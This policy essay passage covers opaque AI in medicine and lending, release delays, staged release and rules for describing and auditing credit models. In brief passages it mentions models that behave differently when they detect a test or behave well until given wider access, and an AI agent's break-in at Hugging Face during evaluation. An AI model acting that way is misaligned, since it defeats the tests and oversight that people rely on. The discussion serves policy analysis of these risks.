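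One of London's examples shows why the exact task matters. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment kept more of them alive. Researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network's prediction was right for patients who received the usual treatment, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed treatment. He has a point, but somebody had to notice the pattern to see the danger. A trial in which doctors used the network to decide whom to send home would also have exposed it, but only after some asthmatic patients had gone home.

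Opponents of London's view add that an accurate system may not improve health if doctors distrust it or misread its output. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. In practice, this is close to London's position, since both allow an opaque system with a limited job.

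### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so a good result is weaker evidence for such a model than for a drug, even if both passed the same number of trials. Being in a trial does not change how a drug acts, but it may change how patients and doctors behave, so researchers often conceal who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo.

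Drug trials also resemble later use more closely than AI tests do. The people in a trial have the disease, take a set dose, and have bodies that work much like those of future patients. London admits that the match is imperfect, because patients in ordinary clinics are often older or have other illnesses. But the gap is far larger for a general-purpose agent, because after release people give it tasks that its developer never thought of and connect it to software that did not exist during testing.

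Harm from a drug usually builds up over many patients, and doctors can stop prescribing it when reports of injuries arrive. But copies of an AI agent share the same tendencies and can act at once, so the first serious failure could be very large.

Drug approval also takes much longer than model testing. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. Developers test models for weeks or months. Anyone who cites drug approval as a reason to release an unexplained agent should be prepared to test it for much longer than any developer does now.

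The comparison works well for the hospital's X-ray classifier, which does one job on similar images and does not appear able to distinguish a trial from a normal working day.

### What waiting would cost

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a year's delay would lead to many deaths. His forecast comes from someone who sells AI, but so does the forecast that agents could soon take over the internet. It would be inconsistent to assume a model is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and then dismiss its benefits as speculation.

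The trade-off can be written as follows, where *p*₀ is the chance of a disaster if developers release now, *p*₁ the chance if they wait, *H* the harm, and *B* the benefits lost through waiting. The factor *s* is the share of the reduction in risk that survives when other developers do not wait:

net gain from waiting = *s* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* − *B*

As an invented example, suppose that a disaster would cost $500 billion, that waiting a year to release a model would cut the chance of one from 5% to 2%, and that the delay would forgo $10 billion in benefits. If everybody waits, the net gain is $5 billion. If rivals release similar models anyway and only a third of the risk reduction survives, waiting produces a net loss of $5 billion. People who fear human extinction would put the cost of a disaster so high that almost any reduction in risk would outweigh the lost benefits. For everyone else,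 whether waiting is worthwhile depends heavily on what rivals do.

The leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, which is why Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial. A company that waited alone for several years would stop being competitive, and its caution would protect few people. A law that bound every company in the country would raise *s* considerably but would not bind developers abroad. One reason Amodei gives for rejecting a halt is the risk that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

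Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Dario Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, but finds Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. The lead would allow some delay, but perhaps not enough. In 2025 Amodei hoped for a lead of one or two years, while even by his most optimistic dates, a reliable way to examine very powerful AI would arrive three years after the AI itself.

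The value of a delay also depends on what researchers do with it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because trying to learn about alignment from the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He expects much more from an extra year or two now, since current models misbehave in ways researchers can study.

### Narrower and staged release

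A developer can also release a model to fewer people, or for fewer purposes, and widen access as evidence accumulates. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes a similar arrangement.

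Staged release helps most against misuse, because it keeps the most dangerous abilities away from most people. It protects less against a harmful tendency in the model itself, which could appear even when a trustworthy partner is using it. Still, a small group of users is easier to monitor, and the developer can withdraw access if something goes wrong. Staged release would probably reveal tendencies that show up in ordinary work, but it would be much less likely to reveal one that appears only in rare conditions, or a model that behaves well until it has wider access.

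A ban on public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was evaluating its agents. A rule meant to stop such incidents would also have to cover use inside the company, including the tests that are supposed to show whether release is safe.

Staged release also depends on being able to reverse a decision. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards, and no regulator can recall the model. The safety argument is therefore strongest against publishing the weights of a model that could do grave harm, and much weaker against giving a few monitored customers access to it on the developer's own servers.

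### Paying for faster interpretability

Governments could shorten the wait by funding interpretability research. FAS's policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* warns that officials may otherwise have to choose between deploying powerful opaque systems and falling behind countries that do. It recommends grants, prizes and tax credits, along with research agreements in which federal agencies look for weaknesses in AI systems and interpretability researchers help fix them. Universities and small groups could do much of this work, because many parts of the field do not need huge computing resources.

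The memo also suggests that federal agencies should prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI, especially for high-stakes uses. An agency would count not knowing how a system works as a risk. A supplier could still win a contract with an opaque model, but only if the model was enough better or cheaper to make up for that risk.

To apply that preference, agencies would need to rank systems by how well anyone understands them, which the memo concedes is currently difficult. It proposes that the research it recommends funding should also produce the measurements needed for this ranking. Until then, an agency could fairly easily use the preference to choose a scorecard over a neural network, but would have little basis for choosing between two large language models.

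## How a description requirement could be written and checked

Whoever drafts a description requirement has to specify what the description must contain at a minimum and when an admission of ignorance is enough. A law that required only the truth would block nothing, because a bank that has no idea how its neural network scores applicants could truthfully write "we do not know how it reaches its outputs". But rejecting that sentence in every case would block every opaque system, including an X-ray classifier that did well in trials.

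### How drug labels treat an unknown mechanism

American drug labels have a subsection headed "Mechanism of action". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the manufacturer must use it to summarise what researchers have established about how the drug works in people, from single receptors up to the whole body. If nobody knows the mechanism, the label must contain "a statement about the lack of information". The same requirement applies to the labels of older drugs. A manufacturer of lithium can therefore write on the label that the mechanism is uncertain, and doctors can go on prescribing it.

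The rest of the label must be more detailed, and must cover what the drug is for, the dose, who should not take it and what harm it can do. *Requirements on content and format of labeling*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids even implied claims for a use that lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness. The mechanism can remain unknown because trials justify the drug's use.

The label must also list specific gaps in the evidence. If the evidence does not support using a drug in children, the label must state that nobody has established its safety and effectiveness for them. The same applies if the trials included too few people over 65 to show whether they respond differently. A bank could likewise write that it has not tested its model on applicants under 21, which would help a loan officer more than a general warning that models make mistakes.

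Weaker evidence also limits what a manufacturer may claim on the label. When the only data on whether a drug passes into breast milk come from animals, the manufacturer may state only whether the drug appeared in the animals' milk, and must name the species. A similar rule could require a developer that had traced a circuit in a readable imitation of its model to report the finding as one about the imitation.

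The drug label is a better pattern for the X-ray classifier than for the credit model, because an applicant who is refused credit needs the reasons for her own refusal.

### Three designs to borrow from

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises banks and insurers. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers their models, from simple statistical formulas to machine learning. Each institution rates the risk of each model, and the rating determines how much documentation and review the model needs and how senior the person approving it must be.

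Under OSFI's guideline, the institution decides how explainable a model has to be and considers other controls for black boxes, so an explanation is not strictly required. The institution may approve a model with known weaknesses if there are compensating safeguards, or if the model's "stakeholder group" justifies using it. OSFI's definition of a stakeholder includes the model's developers and users, so the people who want the model can supply the justification.

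California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of the largest general-purpose models. Before or at release, a developer must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, the restrictions on its use, and the languages and kinds of output it supports. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part. The report doesn't have to cover how the model works, so a developer that doesn't know can comply by leaving the subject out, as under the "publish what you know" rule in the bank example.

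Mukundan and colleagues, who analysed the employer's retention model, propose what they call a Validity Case. In it, an institution states each claim that it relies on when it makes decisions about people, gives the evidence, and says where the evidence stops. Mukundan and colleagues attach a consequence to each of four findings:

1. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution rewords or withdraws it before relying on it.
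2. If the claim makes sense but the evidence is too thin, the institution gathers more, narrows the use or holds off.
3. If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may go ahead with that use only.
4. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution suspends the use, finds out how far the problem extends and reconsiders past decisions.

The employer would have to drop the claim about diligence. It also could not reject low scorers automatically until it had evidence about the applicants it now wanted to reject, and evidence that rejecting them improved its recruitment. The same procedure could be used to check a lender's claim that it refused an applicant mainly because of her new account.

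Of the three designs, only the Validity Case ties the permitted use directly to the evidence for an institution's claims. It is also the only one that no legislature or regulator has adopted. Mukundan and colleagues themselves say one thing still to be tested is whether different assessors would reach consistent findings.

### Which uses the rule covers

SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. That threshold is easy to check, but it excludes ordinary credit models, however many people are refused credit because of them. The law also counts a model as deployed only when someone outside the company can use it for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

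OSFI starts with a broad definition of a model, which covers almost any calculation that turns data into results, and then lets institutions exempt models with negligible risk if they approve and track the exemptions. Mukundan and colleagues would also cover advisory scores that materially affect how an institution treats someone.

A rule for lending should cover any system whose output affects whether people get credit or on what terms, regardless of its technology or what the bank calls it. This includes a program that only selects files for checks, which the French judges left out when they examined demands that people repay benefits.

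### What the description must contain at each level of stakes

An organisation can find out a system's role and inputs without understanding its reasoning, so a rule need not accept "we don't know" as a description of the role or inputs. It should accept an admission that the reasoning is unknown only if other evidence justifies using the system and nobody needs the missing explanation to contest a decision. For the systems discussed so far, this would mean roughly the following.

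| Use | Role and inputs | Reasoning | Is "we do not know" enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | A general notice | Nothing | Yes |
| X-ray classifier, with a radiologist reading every image | The task, the machines tested and the radiologist's part | Whatever researchers have confirmed | Yes, with good trial results for that task |
| Credit refusals | Stated for each decision | The main reasons, tested for accuracy | Only if a person decides on grounds of her own |
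| Benefit cuts and dismissals by public bodies | Stated for each decision | The rules, set in advance, and how they applied | Only if a person decides on grounds of her own |
| General-purpose agent | Its tools, permissions and limits, with a log of what it did | Whatever researchers have confirmed | Only with a separate safety case for the setting |

OSFI's list of minimum records would cover most of the role and input columns. For any model with more than negligible risk, an institution must record the version, the data sources, the approved uses, the limitations, who reviewed and approved it, and the date of the next review. The list has no entry for how the model reaches its results, although OSFI expects the model's other documentation to describe its assumptions and methodology.

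A limit on use also has to reach the people who use the system. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a restriction may have little effect if it appears only in a technical document. For example, if a bank has not tested its model on applicants under 21, the loan officer's screen should not show a score for a 20-year-old.

### Who checks

OSFI requires a review that is independent of the model's development, but the reviewers may be the institution's own staff. Staff reviewers know the business and can see everything, though they also work for the company that wants the model.

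According to the advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), SB 53 passed without a systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's Attorney General. The law does protect whistleblowers, including employees who report that a developer has broken it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper led by Scott Singer, gives a more hopeful account. It describes California's law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify what the companies say. How well this works depends on choices California is still making, such as how detailed the companies' published frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The paper also calls for California to strengthen its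 capacity to evaluate models. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks, so weak implementation in California could spread to other states.

California's legislature has since passed another bill, SB 813, which would have a state agency certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators also relied on a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong, but an investigator who depends on a company for the means to investigate can't easily continue if the company stops cooperating.

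Checking a credit model costs far less, because each run takes a fraction of a second. A regulator could appoint the analysts itself and recover the cost through a levy on all lenders, so that no lender chose or paid its own analysts. The analysts would need to test the system the lender actually uses, including its pass mark and business rules, and compare its results with the log of real decisions.

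### What an update triggers

Banks retrain credit models, and a retrained model can reach the same accuracy in a different way. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. OSFI's more specific triggers include changes to a model's algorithms or parameters, new data sources, altered data definitions, and results that drift past a set threshold. Mukundan and colleagues add changes in the people or the workflow to which the system applies.

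A drug manufacturer must correct a label when new information makes it inaccurate, even if the drug hasn't changed. A description requirement needs the same rule. If a bank learns that "number of addresses" mostly reflects how often employers move their staff, its description of that input was wrong all along, and the bank should correct it without waiting for the next version of the model.

Reviewing every small change in full would be wasteful. A bank could automatically repeat its tests of the stated reasons after each retraining and call in the outside analyst only if the results changed by more than an agreed amount. A new type of model or a new source of data would always need the full review.

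### Trade secrets

SB 53 lets developers redact their published reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, so readers can at least see that something is missing. They must also keep the full version for five years.

For lenders, the European approach of showing secrets to the regulator or court is a better starting point than the French approach of excluding secret algorithms, because it lets the analyst check a formula without revealing it to competitors. But a bank should not be able to withhold its main reasons for refusing an applicant by calling them a trade secret, because it would then owe the applicant no explanation.

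### When a description proves false

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. The penalty clause names only large developers, although the ban on false statements about risk covers smaller ones too. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest large developer, and only the Attorney General can sue. A developer that misdescribed how its model reasons would violate that ban only if the error mattered to catastrophic risk, and even then the law would not take the model off the market.

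The ban also excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Some defence like this is necessary because honest analysts will sometimes be wrong about a neural network. But a bank might sincerely believe explanations it never tested. A lending rule should therefore treat a statement about a model's reasoning as reasonable only if the lender tested it first.

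An applicant might also sue for negligent misrepresentation. According to DLA Piper's *Explainability, misrepresentation, and the commercialization of artificial intelligence* (2024), she would not need to prove dishonesty, but she would have to show a special relationship that gave the bank a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. If she sold investments at a loss to bring her balance up to $14,000 and the bank refused her again, she could probably show reliance and loss. But it is doubtful whether a lender has a special relationship with someone it turned away, and most refused applicants lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

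The fourth finding in the Validity Case suggests a better remedy, which is to stop relying on the system for the affected decisions and reopen the old ones. The rule also has to treat a bank that admits it doesn't know the system's reasons more leniently than one that gives a false description, or banks will learn to invent reasons. A bank that makes this admission should lose only the uses of the system that depend on knowing the reasons.

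### How such rules fail, and what could help

A vague description such as "The model considers a range of financial factors" is true of nearly every credit model. Rules can be just as vague. The regulator OSFI says in the letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23* that it added guidance on explainability because institutions had asked for it, but the final guideline doesn't define explainability or set a minimum level of it.

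A regulator can test whether a description is too vague, though not whether it is false, with the measure that Mayne and colleagues applied to models' explanations. People who have never seen the model would predict its decisions in new cases, with and without the description. If the description raises their accuracy only from 70% to 71%, that is about 3% of the possible improvement, and a rule could require at least a third.

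A bank's staff, or a language model, can write a plausible reason for any refusal once they know the result. Explanations can also be deliberately misleading and still score well on a standard measure. Mahale cites research showing that two common measures of explanation quality can rise even when the model's predictions and explanations stay the same.

The remedy is to have a second analyst repeat the analysis from the model and the applicant's data, without seeing the bank's answer. The regulator should choose the cases, and the bank should have to state its method and the comparison it will use before it sees the cases.

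Two analysts can still share a mistake, so the second analyst should also change facts that the letter does not mention and rerun the model. With 40 inputs and 300 refusals, changing each input once takes 12,000 runs, and changing every pair of inputs takes another 234,000. A computer can do that quickly for a credit model, but the test is not feasible for a language model that reads whole loan files, because nobody can list everything in a file that might matter.

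An institution can fill in every box on a template and still have no good evidence. Mukundan and colleagues write that "a completed template alone provides no assurance". They propose that the assessor set the standard of evidence before testing, where possible, and not let an average hide a serious weakness on one question behind strong results on another. The regulator can also require the reviewer to name the evidence that would have led to a refusal, which is hard to do if the review could only have ended in approval.

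A lender may respond to the rule by replacing a good neural network with a simpler scorecard that performs worse. The lender can then easily explain its refusals in its letters to applicants, but it wrongly refuses more people, who never learn that a better model would have accepted them.

One remedy is to make lenders report how accurate the rejected model was on the same loans, so that the regulator can see how much the rule reduces accuracy. Another is to let lenders use the opaque model where they don't have to give reasons. It could approve loans, since approved applicants have nothing to contest, or select files for a second look. An applicant whose file isn't selected loses a chance for reasons nobody can give, but the lender can mostly fix this by giving a second look to anyone who asks. The lender would still have to test the approvals for discrimination.

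### A model clause for the lender

The following clause puts these choices together for consumer credit. The numbers in it are judgements that a regulator could change.

1. A lender may use an automated system to refuse credit or worsen its terms only while the regulator holds an up-to-date description of the system.
2. The description must state what part the output plays in decisions, what information the system receives and from where, and how the lender identifies the main reasons for a refusal, including the comparison it uses.
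3. A lender may declare that it does not know how a system reaches its outputs. It may then use the system to approve credit, or to select and prepare files. Every refusal must come from an employee who has read the original file and gives her own reasons, or from a system that has passed the test in paragraph 4. Any refused applicant may ask for an employee's review.
4. To use a system for refusals, the lender must pass a test on 300 refusals, real or simulated, that the regulator picks at random. An independent analyst works out the main reasons without seeing the lender's answers. She then reruns the system to check that correcting those reasons would change the result, and would still do so after ordinary changes in the applicant's life. The lender passes if its reasons hold in at least 285 cases.
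5. The lender must repeat the test after any material change to the system, its data or its pass mark. Until it passes, paragraph 3 applies.
6. A lender may keep trade secrets from the public, but not from the regulator or the analyst. It may not withhold the reasons for a refusal from the applicant.
7. If a description proves false, the lender must stop the affected refusals, tell the applicants and reconsider their cases. It must also pay a penalty unless it had tested the statement and had good grounds for it.

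A lender whose reasons were wrong in 10% of cases would pass the test in paragraph 4 less than one time in a hundred, while one whose reasons were wrong in 3% of cases would nearly always pass.

The clause would permit the points-based scorecard, whose reasons anyone can recalculate. It would not ban neural networks outright. A network with a few dozen named inputs could refuse applicants if its reasons passed the test, though nobody can say in advance how many networks would pass. A network that failed the test could still approve loans and flag files.

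The bank could keep the language model that summarises loan files, but an officer would have to read the file itself before refusing anyone, which would take back some of the time saved. The agent could ask applicants for missing papers but could not close a file by itself, because closing it amounts to a refusal. No one could paste the model's account of its reasoning into a letter without first testing that account.

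The letter that told an applicant to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000 would fail the test if the model would also refuse her at $15,000, or at age 34. The bank would then have to find a reason that passed, or have an officer read her file and decide.
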